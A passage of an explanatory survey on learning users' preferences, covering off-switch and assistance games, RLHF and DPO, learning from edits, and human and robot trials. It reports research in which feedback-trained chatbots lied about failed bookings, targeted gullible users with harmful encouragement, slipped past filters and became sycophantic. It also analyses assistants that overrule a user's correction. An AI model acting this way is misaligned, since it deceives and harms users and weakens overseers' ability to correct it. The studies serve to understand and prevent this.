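The argument for waiting is weaker if the user makes mistakes. If they give the wrong answer with probability p, waiting is worth 0.7 − 1.3p, and the assistant should still wait unless p is above 46%. But if the assistant is 99% sure that the email is good, sending it is worth 0.97 and waiting is worth 0.99 − 1.01p, so it should wait only if the user is wrong less than 2% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

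This matters for preference learning because every comparison makes the system more confident. If its confidence is justified, overruling a mistaken user may do little harm. But a system that lacks an important feature, or assumes the wrong alternatives, can become confident in the wrong utility function and then treat a valid correction as an error.

Even a user who never makes mistakes may not know everything the assistant knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an assistant that has code for deleting files. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for:

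| Operating system | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

All four combinations are equally likely, and the two can't share what they know. If the assistant always waits, the user's best policy is to block the code on version 1.0 and allow it on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. They average 1.75 if the assistant runs older code without asking and waits only on newer code. So an assistant that shares the user's goal and is uncertain won't necessarily defer. Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is optimal when the assistant's information adds nothing to the user's. Between these cases, giving the user more information can make the assistant defer less.

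### Putting assistance games into practice

Planning in an assistance game is much harder than fitting a utility function, because the system has to consider how each of its actions might change what it learns later. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that exact planning is still too slow for a robot to do while helping someone, and solves a class of problems in which one step is enough to resolve the robot's uncertainty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for repeated interactions. The algorithms are guaranteed to approach at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

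*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to building houses in a version of Minecraft, a video game played with blocks. Only the player can see the plan of the house, which is one of more than 10^400 possible plans. The assistant uses a neural network to predict the plan and the player's next actions, then searches through possible sequences of moves. With a simulated player, the assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the player's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert reduced them only to 241.

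Real players rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. The players were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, after a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them.

The same study provides evidence against the noisy-choice formula, at least for small actions. Laidlaw and colleagues tested several ways of predicting what players would do next. A model that approximated the formula had a prediction error of 12.2, compared with 1.9 for a model trained to imitate recordings of five people. People often make moves that don't serve the goal efficiently, and an assistant that assumes otherwise may misread them.

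### From video clips to language models

Preference-based reinforcement learning leaves out most of this interaction. The person doesn't act alongside the system but only compares examples of its behaviour, and the system learns to do more of what they prefer. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled up this approach by using neural networks both to choose actions and to predict reward. Three processes ran at the same time:

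1. The agent acted in a video game or robot simulation and learned to maximize the predicted reward.
2. A person watched two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. They could also call it a tie or decline to compare them.
3. The reward predictor learned from the answers. It added up the predicted reward over each clip and used the Bradley–Terry model to turn the difference into a probability.

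Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. The predictor therefore gave the worse clip at least a 5% probability of being chosen, however large the difference between the two, which limited the effect of careless answers. To choose which clips to show, they trained several predictors and picked pairs for which the predictions differed. On some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

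Contractors answered a typical question in three to five seconds and spent between 30 minutes and five hours on each experiment. For eight simulated robot tasks, the agent learned from 700 comparisons. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's experience, and on some tasks training on this feedback worked better than training on the real reward. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which nobody had a reward formula.

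The contractors received a one- or two-sentence description of each task and judged which clip fitted it better, not which clip they liked more. Christiano and colleagues described their method as a special case of an assistance game in which the person can only state preferences, but these preferences came from the experimenters' instructions.

Researchers then applied the same approach to language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT. People preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

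### The RLHF pipeline

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual process, which starts with a language model that has already learned to predict text:

1. Train the model to imitate good responses to the kinds of request it will receive. The result also serves as the reference model.
2. Give it a prompt and have it write two responses. Ask a person which is better, and repeat this for many prompts.
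3. Train a reward model r(x, y) on the answers. This uses the same Bradley–Terry loss as the email example, with a neural network in place of the two weights.
4. Use reinforcement learning to make the language model write responses that score highly, while penalizing it for moving too far from the reference model.

The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only for responses similar to those that people compared. Without it, the language model might find strange text that scores highly by mistake, or give much the same response every time. For a single prompt, step 4 maximizes

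Σ π(y) [r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))],

where π(y) is the probability that the model writes response y, π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

### Deriving DPO

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to optimize the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning:

1. Define a new model by π*(y) = π_ref(y)e^(r(y)/β)/Z. It takes the reference model's probabilities and raises those of high-reward responses. Z is the number that makes the results add up to 1.
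2. Take logarithms and rearrange to get r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z.
3. Substitute this into the objective, which becomes β ln Z − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π*(y)). The first term doesn't depend on π. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π and π*, which is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. So π* is the best possible model.
4. Put the expression for r into the Bradley–Terry model. Calculating Z would mean adding up every possible text, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other.
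5. Train the language model directly on the preference pairs by minimizing the average of

−ln s(β ln(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β ln(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))),

where y_w is the preferred response, y_l is the other one and s is the logistic function.

For example, suppose the reference model writes each of the four drafts 25% of the time, and the rewards equal the utilities of the user who dislikes formality. With β at 1, the best model writes A 11% of the time, B 20%, C 24% and D 45%. With β at 0.1, it writes D 99.7% of the time. We can also recover the rewards from the probabilities. When β is 1, ln(0.45/0.25) − ln(0.24/0.25) is about 0.6, which is the utility gap between D and C.

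Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. The step is larger when the model currently ranks the two responses in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model could start producing degenerate text.

In principle, DPO loses nothing by leaving out the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that for any reward function consistent with the Bradley–Terry model, some language model can represent it up to a constant for each prompt. Comparisons can't determine that constant, and it doesn't affect which language model is best. In their experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as the standard method. But DPO learns from whatever pairs it receives, so it doesn't help choose informative ones.

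Misra and colleagues, who apply DPO to users' edits, point out that the number of changes also measures cost. In Jeon and colleagues' terms, imitating the edited text treats the edit as a choice from all possible texts, while DPO treats it as a choice between the original and the edited version.

### Many raters instead of one user

RLHF uses the same mathematics as learning one person's preferences, but the evidence usually comes from different people. Misra and colleagues contrast paid annotators, whose work typically needs quality checks, with users who edit a draft because they need it themselves. An annotator can judge whether an email is clear and polite but has to guess whether a particular sender would find it too formal.

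Developers also usually train a single reward model on all the annotators' answers, which averages out differences such as the two email users' opposite tastes in formality.

Pooling can also give people a reason to misrepresent what they want. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study a robot that watches several people choose and then maximizes the sum of their utilities. C and D have the same total utility for the two email users, so either user could get their favourite by slightly exaggerating their feelings about formality. The paper examines how much this temptation is reduced when exaggerating means making a worse choice for oneself.

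Because the language model normally writes both responses in a pair, Tucker and colleagues classify ordinary RLHF as a dueling bandit problem.

Laidlaw and colleagues add that RLHF rewards responses that annotators like, which can include responses that mislead them. Since each response gets its own rating, the model also has little incentive to ask a question that would help it later in the conversation. They propose training language models in an assistance game instead. One model would play a user with a written task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it by the end of the conversation. Misleading the simulated user wouldn't help the assistant if the judge detected it. This works in training because the task is known, but the assistant would still have to infer what a real user wanted.

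### Written principles and AI judges

In 2025 Laidlaw and colleagues still described imitation followed by RLHF, or a variant of it, as the dominant way to train general AI assistants. Misra and colleagues wrote in 2026 that developers typically hire annotators both to write model responses and to compare pairs. Human judgements are expensive, but developers can get some comparisons from another language model instead. Rafailov and colleagues describe this method for qualities such as harmlessness. People write a rubric, a language model uses it to judge pairs of responses, and its judgements are added to the training data.

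An AI judge can label far more pairs than people can, but its choices are evidence about the rubric and how the judge interprets it. If the rubric favours formal business emails, the judge will pick C over D for every user, including the one who would rather send D. More of these judgements would reduce the reward model's uncertainty without adding any information about that user.

A developer may want only some qualities of a response to vary by user. Jeon and colleagues note that adapting a system to its users takes control away from its designers, which may be acceptable for a household robot but not for a self-driving car. A developer could use written principles to set limits for everyone, then use each person's comparisons and edits to choose among the responses allowed. For emails, the principles might rule out insults and false statements, while the user's edits would determine the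 level of formality.

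## Experiments with simulated users

A program can simulate a person who compares or edits drafts. Experimenters choose the program's preferences, so they can measure exactly how well each output satisfies them. They can also easily run thousands of rounds, repeat them with one thing changed, and study situations in which experimenting on people would be wrong. The exoskeleton method's developers, for example, tested it in simulation before testing it with people walking.

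For systems that write text, the simulated user is usually another language model. Its preferences come either from training on human judgements or from written instructions.

### Learning from a better writer

In 2024, Tucker and colleagues introduced CoRLL as the first coactive learning algorithm for language models. Their regret theorem doesn't guarantee that such an algorithm will work, so they tested it with simulated users. CoRLL repeats these steps:

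1. Sample k responses to a prompt from the current model.
2. Score each response by how much more probable it is under the current model than under the original one. Show the user the response with the highest score.
3. Store the user's reply as preferred to the response shown.
4. Update the model with DPO, taking one training step for each batch of pairs (typically 64).

To build the simulated user, Tucker and colleagues trained an "expert" model on existing preference data for each task. They defined the true utility of a response as

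U(x, y) = 0.1 × ln(expert's probability of writing y / original model's probability of writing y).

A response therefore has a utility of 0.23 if the expert is ten times as likely as the original model to write it. CoRLL received the user's replies but not these utilities.

The simulated user replied in one of two ways. In the "minimally informative" version, the expert wrote several candidates, and the user returned the worst one that still beat the proposal. In the editing version, the expert rewrote only the last few tokens (words or pieces of words) of the proposal. CoRLL improved even when the expert rewrote just the last five tokens of a summary. Tucker and colleagues expect people to give stronger feedback, since a person would fix the worst words instead of the last ones.

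They used a model with 124 million parameters to complete film reviews, one with 7 billion to summarise Reddit posts, and one with 13 billion to act as a helpful assistant. For comparison, they also trained the larger models on dueling feedback. The current model wrote two responses, and the expert's utility function picked the winner without error. OpenAI's GPT-4 then judged each trained model against the original:

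| Feedback | Win rate on summaries | Win rate on assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal improvements, no errors | 67.4% | 58.8% |
| Minimal improvements, with errors | 67.3% | 58.9% |
| Dueling comparisons, no errors | 56.0% | 54.4% |

GPT-4 made 2,000 judgements for each figure, but on only 100 prompts. The gap of about 11 points on summaries is fairly convincing, while chance could explain much of the 4-point gap on assistance.

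The cause of the gap is less clear. Each improvement contained text from an expert that already did the task well, whereas each comparison only ranked two of the learner's own attempts. If the expert had written one of the two options in every comparison, both conditions would have produced nearly the same data. The experiment therefore mostly measures the value of seeing a better writer's text. The theory of coactive learning predicts this advantage, but only when users can write something better than the learner's attempt.

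The film-review experiments varied the strength of the feedback. Replies that closed more of the gap to the best candidate made learning faster, but even the weakest replies did about as well as dueling comparisons. Sampling three responses and showing the best worked better than sampling only one, but sampling nine added little. Tucker and colleagues think the larger models could have done better, since they sampled only one response to save computing.

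Even a simulated preference can be hard to specify. Tucker and colleagues first based the utility of a film review only on how positive it was. The expert learned to add the same text to every review, so the researchers had to add a term for fluency.

### Small mistakes and large ones

In the version with errors, the simulated user returned its best candidate even when that candidate was worse than the proposal. This became more common as the learner improved. By the end, the user returned a worse response over 35% of the time on summaries and over 45% on assistance, but the win rates barely changed.

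The regret theorem weights errors by the utility they lose, so an error rate of 45% matters less if the errors are small. Most of these errors were probably small, because an expert whose best candidate fails to beat a proposal probably comes close. Tucker and colleagues also added errors on purpose in the film-review task, until about 40% of pairs were in the wrong order, and CoRLL still improved. But the added errors normally used the best response among those worse than the proposal, which again kept the mistakes small. CoRLL might work less well with a person who deletes an important paragraph or makes the same mistake every time.

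### Writing the preference down

CoRLL changes the model's weights, which gets expensive if every user needs their own version. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, leave the model unchanged and learn a short description of what the user likes, such as "bullet points, brief". They call the general approach PRELUDE and their algorithm CIPHER. An email assistant using CIPHER would handle each request like this:

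1. Find the most similar earlier requests and retrieve the descriptions stored with them.
2. Ask the language model to merge these into one description.
3. Include the description in the prompt and write a draft.
4. If the user changes more than a small amount, ask the language model what preference would explain the changes. Otherwise, keep the description from step 2.
5. Store the description with the request.

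The user can read and correct the description, which isn't possible with a list of learned weights. CIPHER can also learn that someone writes informally to friends and formally to their manager.

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on summarising 200 documents and writing 200 emails, with GPT-4 as the simulated user. The user's preference depended on the source of the material. For example, the preference was playful storytelling for news articles and bullet points for Wikipedia pages, and CIPHER had to infer which applied. Compared with no learning, CIPHER reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. Methods that learned a single preference for all documents increased editing of summaries by 20–35% over the same baseline.

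The user still made about five times as many changes with CIPHER as when Gao and colleagues put the true description in the prompt. For emails, the version of CIPHER with the least editing produced descriptions that were closest to the right one of four preferences only 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Some of the preferences overlap ("informal" and "casual tone", for instance), so a description can be useful without being the closest match. A large drop in editing is therefore weak evidence that a system has identified what the user wants.

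Gao and colleagues also asked three people to edit 20 summaries, some written by CIPHER and some written using the true description. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged and 77% of the others. The people were following preferences the researchers had assigned, so this tested whether CIPHER had carried out an instruction rather than whether it could learn a person's own taste.

### An edit as an example, a preference or a cost

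When a user changes draft A into draft B, an assistant can learn from the edit in three ways. It can imitate B, infer that the user prefers B to A, or treat the number of changes as a penalty for writing A. Misra and colleagues compared these approaches on the email and summary tasks from PRELUDE.

If the ideal model writes D 45% of the time and C 24% of the time, the balance assumption requires a user who sees C to be 1.9 times as likely to change it to D as a user who sees D is to change it to C. The theory predicts that imitation will perform worse when edits rarely reach the best response, and that preference learning will depend less on how close each edit comes to it.

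To test this, Misra and colleagues simulated two kinds of user with the language model Qwen 3 32B. A strong user edits a draft to satisfy every preference on its list, while a weak user picks only some of them to satisfy each time. Both would be satisfied with the same final draft, but the weak user takes longer to reach it. The users' instructions don't enforce the balance assumption, so the experiment also tests whether the theory's predictions hold without it.

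The assistant, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails. It then wrote 200 drafts for a strong user, whichever kind of user had supplied the training data. The table gives the average number of word changes divided by the number of words in the draft, so lower is better:

| Method | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
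|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference learning (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Imitation and DPO combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Imitation nearly halved the editing of summaries when it learned from a strong user but barely reduced it with a weak one. This fits the theory, although the weak-user result varied a lot between the three runs. DPO did equally well on emails with either kind of user, which also fits the theory.

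The theory didn't predict that DPO would fail on summaries, where learning from a strong user made the drafts worse than no training at all. Models trained with DPO, alone or in combination, tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit. Misra and colleagues trimmed the repetition before measuring the cost, so these methods look slightly better in the results than they were.

Combining the two training objectives worked best on summaries but did not help on emails with a weak user. The switching method keeps the three trained models and uses a bandit algorithm to find the one whose output the current user edits least. It was not the best in any column, because it spends some rounds trying the worse models, but it was always close. Misra and colleagues analysed learning from cost mathematically but found it too difficult to implement, so they report no experimental result for it.

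The broad pattern was the same when a different language model, Llama 3.3 70B, simulated the user at test time. But both simulated users followed the same written preferences, so we can't infer from their agreement whether people edit in the same way.

### When approval is easy to win

All these methods assume that users reward good responses and correct bad ones. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) studies what happens when some users approve of responses that harm them. The researchers had a chatbot talk to simulated users, who gave it a thumbs up or down. They then trained the chatbot to produce approved responses more often, and repeated the process with the new version.

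In one task, the user asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. Users tended to give a thumbs down when the chatbot admitted the problem, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that they might not want to travel after all. In another task, users said they wanted to take drugs or commit violence, and the chatbot learned to encourage them because they approved when it did.

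Most people seeking help wouldn't reward that, so Williams and colleagues repeated the second task with only 2% of users rewarding it. These users' background information hinted that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in this small group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In a narrow sense, this is successful personalization, since each user got responses they would approve of.

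Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't distinguish this chatbot from the original. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to change its behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often worked better. But in the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying and instead learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

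Williams and colleagues decided how the susceptible users would respond, so their experiment can't show how many real people would respond that way. But it does show that a system can learn to find and exploit such users even when they are rare. The experiment used ratings rather than comparisons or edits, but edits could create a similar incentive. Someone who believes a false booking confirmation has no reason to change it, so the lie would count as a success for a system that minimises editing.

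Comparisons can have this effect too. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two language models to win the approval of simulated customers, voters and social media users, who chose between pairs of messages. Harmful content, such as false claims about a product, increased in 18 of 20 measurements, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. Most of the changes were small in absolute terms. For example, one model's rate of misleading sales pitches rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. The largest relative increase was in made-up information in the other model's social media posts, which rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, while the first model's posts became more accurate.

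El and Zou also showed real people product descriptions the model wrote before and after training. The people chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. So at least some of what appealed to the simulated customers also appealed to real ones, though the study didn't establish whether false claims were the reason.

Training on real preference data can have a similar effect. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on people's judgements of chatbot responses. The models became half a point more sycophantic on a ten-point scale, and people rated more sycophantic conversations higher.

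### How simulated users differ from people

The same study includes an unusually direct test of simulated users. Kirk and colleagues had 530 people talk to four models and rank them, then asked GPT-4o to play each person and do the same. They gave GPT-4o each person's demographic details and the person's own description of their values and how they wanted an AI to behave.

In aggregate, the simulated users ranked the four models in the same order as the people did. But they picked the favourite of the person they were simulating only 32% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. This rose to 40% when GPT-4o judged the person's actual conversations instead of holding its own. By comparison, people's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. Simulated users also chose the model listed first in 45% of trials, even though the order was random. A simulation like this can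 help a developer choose between methods, but it is weak evidence of whether a system has learned what a particular person wants.

Even conclusions about methods may not carry over from simulated users to people. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) ran a simplified version of the PRELUDE experiment, first with GPT-4o as the user and then with people. They compared two methods that learn from edits against a baseline that does not learn. In the simulation, both learning methods reduced editing after a single article, then stopped improving.

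With human participants, showing the model previous edits produced no significant improvement. Keeping a running list of preferences reduced editing, but all eight people in that group had mostly cut sentences, and Gröner and Chiou saw signs of fatigue. This method also took longer to load, which may have driven away the more careful participants. The researchers excluded 34 people who had rushed or left the first summary unchanged. That left only 30, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

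GPT-4o's edited summaries for children averaged 157 tokens, while people's averaged 88. GPT-4o also made more extreme and more consistent changes, which makes a preference easier to infer. A person may leave a draft unedited because it's good enough or because they're tired of editing. Simulated users don't tire, so a draft they leave unedited probably matches the preference they simulate.

Other comparisons found similar problems in conversations where an AI agent does a task for the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people. The simulated users were too cooperative, rarely showed realistic frustration or ambiguity, and gave more positive feedback than people did, which made agents look more successful than they were with people. More capable language models weren't necessarily better at simulating users. In *Lost in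 Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues found that an agent's success rate could change by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. The simulations were also less accurate for some groups of people, including speakers of Indian English.

The simulated users in the CoRLL and PRELUDE experiments also never change their minds. A person might start editing an email that declines a meeting and then decide to attend. The final version would be very different from the draft, but the difference wouldn't reflect their taste in emails.

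People also edit to add facts that the system didn't have. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, used records of 30,000 patient visits to study a commercial product that drafts medical notes. They estimate that over 45% of the notes clinicians edited contained at least one change that the system's input didn't support. For example, a doctor might add a test result that nobody mentioned during the recorded visit. A model trained to imitate such edits may learn to invent test results.

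The clinicians' edits aren't public, so Jeong and colleagues built a simulation of this behaviour. They had GPT-5.5 revise language models' hospital summaries to match what clinicians had written about the same patients. Training on all the revisions brought the models' summaries closer to the clinicians' but also added more unsupported claims. Removing the unsupported edits and those that reflected a clinician's personal style kept much of the improvement and largely avoided the unsupported claims. A system meant to learn one person's preferences would need to keep the edits that reflect personal style.

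## Trials with people: search, robots and exoskeletons

The click study by Shivaswamy and Joachims tested whether people's ordinary behaviour supplies improvements on a proposal, which simulated users are programmed to provide. Sixteen students each used Google to answer ten questions, five asking for a piece of information and five for a particular web page.

### Turning clicks into a better ranking

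Students often searched more than once to answer the same question, so Shivaswamy and Joachims grouped the searches by question. Each group contained 2.2 searches and 1.8 clicks on average. For each group, they took the first list of results and put everything the student had clicked in any of its searches at the top. The new list could therefore include a page that only a later search had found.

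To check whether the new list was better, five assessors ranked the results for each question, and the researchers converted the ranks into relevance scores from 0 to 5. They then measured each list by its discounted cumulative gain, which adds up the relevance of the first ten results, giving less weight to results further down the list. In the usual version, the first four results have weights of 1, 0.63, 0.5 and 0.43.

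For example, suppose the first four results have relevance scores of 1, 5, 2 and 4, and the student clicks the second and fourth. Moving the two clicked results to the top changes the order to 5, 4, 1 and 2, which improves the list's score from 6.9 to 8.9.

On this basis, clicks improved about 60% of the rankings and worsened about 10%. In most of the other 30%, the student had clicked only the top result or nothing at all, which left the list unchanged. A search engine can recognise these cases and ignore them. When clicks changed the score, they raised it about six times out of seven.

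A learning system will show people bad lists at first and better ones later, so clicks need to be informative at both stages. About a third of the students saw Google's top ten results in reverse order, and another third saw them with the first two swapped. Clicks implied better rankings in these groups too. But the reversed lists were an easy test. The least relevant results tended to be at the top, so even random clicks would often have improved the order. Shivaswamy and Joachims didn't compare the students' clicks with random ones.

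The relevance scores also came from the assessors, not the students. If a student skipped a good introductory page because they already knew the subject, their sensible click on another page might have been counted as a mistake under the assessors' scores. The study therefore supports using clicks to find results that people generally consider relevant, which is an easier task than learning one person's taste.

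### Correcting a robot's path

A robot arm can carry a knife across a shop counter along many paths, some of them uncomfortably close to the customer. In *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013) taught Baxter, a robot with two seven-joint arms, which paths people prefer. Demonstrating an ideal path would mean choosing the position of every joint at every moment, so they asked people only to improve the path the robot proposed.

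For each task, the robot generates a set of possible paths, scores them with a linear utility function and shows the best ones in a simulator. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, a longer account that adds a second robot called PR2, describes three ways to correct it:

1. The user watches the paths in order of their scores and clicks the first one that is better than the top path.
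2. The user holds Baxter's wrist, which makes the arm feel weightless, and moves it to correct one point on the path.
3. On PR2, which has no weightless mode, the user drags a marker on a screen to correct the point.

The robot then updates its weights with the preference perceptron. The features include how contorted the arm is, how much the object tilts or jerks, and how close it comes to other things. Some features combine the properties of two objects, so the robot can learn, for instance, to keep liquids away from electronics.

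Five undergraduates trained Baxter on ten checkout tasks with items such as knives, eggs and vases, continuing until they were satisfied with each path. Each task took an average of three re-rankings, two corrections by hand and 5.5 minutes. Two more students trained PR2 on household tasks such as pouring water. Both already knew the software, which mattered because dragging markers in a simulator is harder than moving a real arm.

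Users re-ranked paths more often than they moved the arm, and the researchers conjecture that this is because re-ranking is easier. But users relied more on moving the arm when the task was difficult, because it let them fix a particular error precisely. The study recorded only the total time per task, so we can't tell which kind of correction was quicker.

Afterwards, each person rated the paths they had taught and the paths that the others had taught, on a scale from 1 to 5:

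| Person | Robot | Own paths | Other people's paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Baxter | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| 2 | Baxter | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| 3 | Baxter | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| 4 | Baxter | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| 5 | Baxter | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| 6 | PR2 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| 7 | PR2 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

Jain and colleagues report an average difference of 0.6 between the Baxter users' ratings of their own paths and other people's, and conclude that preferences varied slightly. But that figure averages the size of each user's gap and ignores its direction. Two of the five users liked other people's paths better, and across all five, users' own paths scored only 0.24 higher on average. The PR2 users didn't rate their own paths higher. The trial shows that people can teach a robot to move acceptably within minutes, but gives little evidence that the robots learned what distinguishes one user from another.

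### Comparison with other ways of planning a path

The researchers compared coactive learning with other methods using a separate set of paths that experts had rated from 1 to 5. In the table, a score of 1 means that a method always put a top-rated path first. The figures are averages over 20 rounds of feedback, with no earlier training on similar tasks:

| Method | Checkout tasks | Household tasks |
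|---|---|---|
| Avoids collisions only | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Follows hand-written preferences | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Treats each correction as the ideal path | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Treats each correction as an improvement | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The third method wrongly treats each correction as the best possible path, like an email assistant that takes an edited draft to be the best one possible. It accumulates contradictory examples, because each correction is supposed to beat every other path, including later and better corrections. Its disadvantage may also be partly due to the different way it fits its weights.

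The hand-written preferences included rules such as keeping a glass of water upright, but the researchers found others hard to write down, such as not moving heavy objects over fragile ones. The learned methods also depend on the choice of features. On the checkout tasks, coactive learning scored 0.89 with all the features and 0.75 with only those that relate the moving object to nearby surfaces.

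Another program learned from the experts' ratings in advance and received no feedback from the users. In the Baxter trial, users needed about five corrections to get better paths than this program produced. Persons 4 and 5 gave its paths low ratings, perhaps because their preferences differed from the experts', as the researchers suggest. However, they also gave the lowest ratings to their own paths, so they may just have been stricter.

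### CoSpar: comparing walks and suggesting changes

A user who re-ranks paths or moves the arm is telling the robot that one path is better than another. Tucker and colleagues' 2019 exoskeleton method, CoSpar, combines comparisons and suggestions in a single model. They tested it on Atalante, an exoskeleton for people with limited mobility that has 12 motorised joints. They also measured how much energy the wearers used, but this did not reflect their preferences, because Atalante moves the wearers' legs for them.

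Generating a stable gait takes a long time, so the researchers compute a library of gaits in advance. CoSpar then searches the library by combining Self-Sparring with a Gaussian-process model of the wearer's utility function:

1. Select a gait as Self-Sparring does, by drawing a utility function at random.
2. Let the wearer walk with that gait until they are ready to judge it.
3. Ask whether they liked it more or less than the previous gait. They can also say that they have no preference.
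4. Let them suggest a change, and record the suggested gait as preferred to the one they have just tried.
5. Update the model and repeat.

Comparing each walk with the previous one saves effort. Twenty walks give 19 comparisons, whereas trying two new gaits for each comparison would give only 10. The overlapping comparisons also connect all the gaits the person has tried. In principle, the wearer could compare each gait with several earlier ones, but people had difficulty remembering more than two walks at a time.

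A suggestion is less reliable than an edit to an email, because the wearer hasn't yet felt the gait they are asking for. They might request a faster walk and then find it uncomfortable. CoSpar can therefore give suggestions less weight, for instance by assuming that they are noisier. Suppose one gait is better than another by 1 unit of utility, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 for comparisons and 2 for suggestions. Under the model, a comparison favours the better gait 76% of the time and a suggestion does so 64% of the time, so a suggestion changes the estimated utilities less.

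### Simulations and the first trial

In the first simulation, a simple two-legged robot walked with different step lengths, and the simulated user preferred the step length that used less energy per unit of distance. CoSpar quickly found the most efficient step length from comparisons alone.

The second simulation used 100 randomly generated utility functions, each defined over 900 combinations of two settings. CoSpar had 150 walks to find a good combination. It learned most slowly when it tried two new gaits for each comparison, which gave it only 75 comparisons. When it compared each gait with the previous one, it got 149. Adding suggestions improved the results in every version.

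The simulation probably overstates how much suggestions help, though. The program estimated which way utility increased most steeply and suggested a small step in that direction, or made no suggestion when utility was nearly flat. A real wearer might suggest a change in the wrong direction.

Three able-bodied people then used CoSpar to find their preferred step length. The 15 possible lengths ranged from 8 to 18 centimetres and were spaced so that people could tell neighbouring values apart. Each person completed 20 walks, and after each one they could suggest a change of 10% or 20% of the range. After five walks, CoSpar had narrowed its estimate to a fairly small range of step lengths.

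After the 20 walks, the researchers selected the gaits with the highest and lowest estimated utility and one in the middle. Each person tried them in random order and ranked them without knowing which was which. All three people's rankings matched CoSpar's. If they had ranked the gaits at random, the chance of this would have been 1 in 216.

One of the three also tested CoSpar on two settings at a time, first step length and duration, then step length and width, and the blind rankings again agreed with the estimates. The checks show that CoSpar could distinguish good gaits from bad ones for each person, but telling the best of 15 step lengths from the worst is much easier than telling it from the second best.

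The trial also had no control group. Everyone could make suggestions, so the results don't show how much the suggestions added to comparisons alone. The first experiment doesn't test whether CoSpar can search efficiently, since 20 walks were enough to try all 15 step lengths.

### Adjusting six settings at once

CoSpar becomes impractical when there are many gait settings, because it keeps an estimate for every possible gait. If each of six settings can take ten values, there are a million gaits, and the model needs a covariance table with a trillion entries. *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) introduces LineCoSpar, which solves this problem.

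In each round, LineCoSpar draws a line in a random direction through the gait that currently seems best, so moving along the line usually changes several settings at once. It considers only the gaits on that line and those already in the person's answers. With ten points on the line, it would consider at most 68 gaits in the 30th round. In simulations with six settings, LineCoSpar reached good combinations in about 20 rounds when it received suggestions, and took longer without them.

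Six able-bodied people who had never used an exoskeleton tested LineCoSpar. They adjusted the length, duration, width and height of their steps and the tilt of the pelvis in two directions. Each person spent about an hour setting up and another hour walking, and gave feedback on 30 gaits. Then, without being told that the procedure had changed, they compared LineCoSpar's best gait with four random ones.

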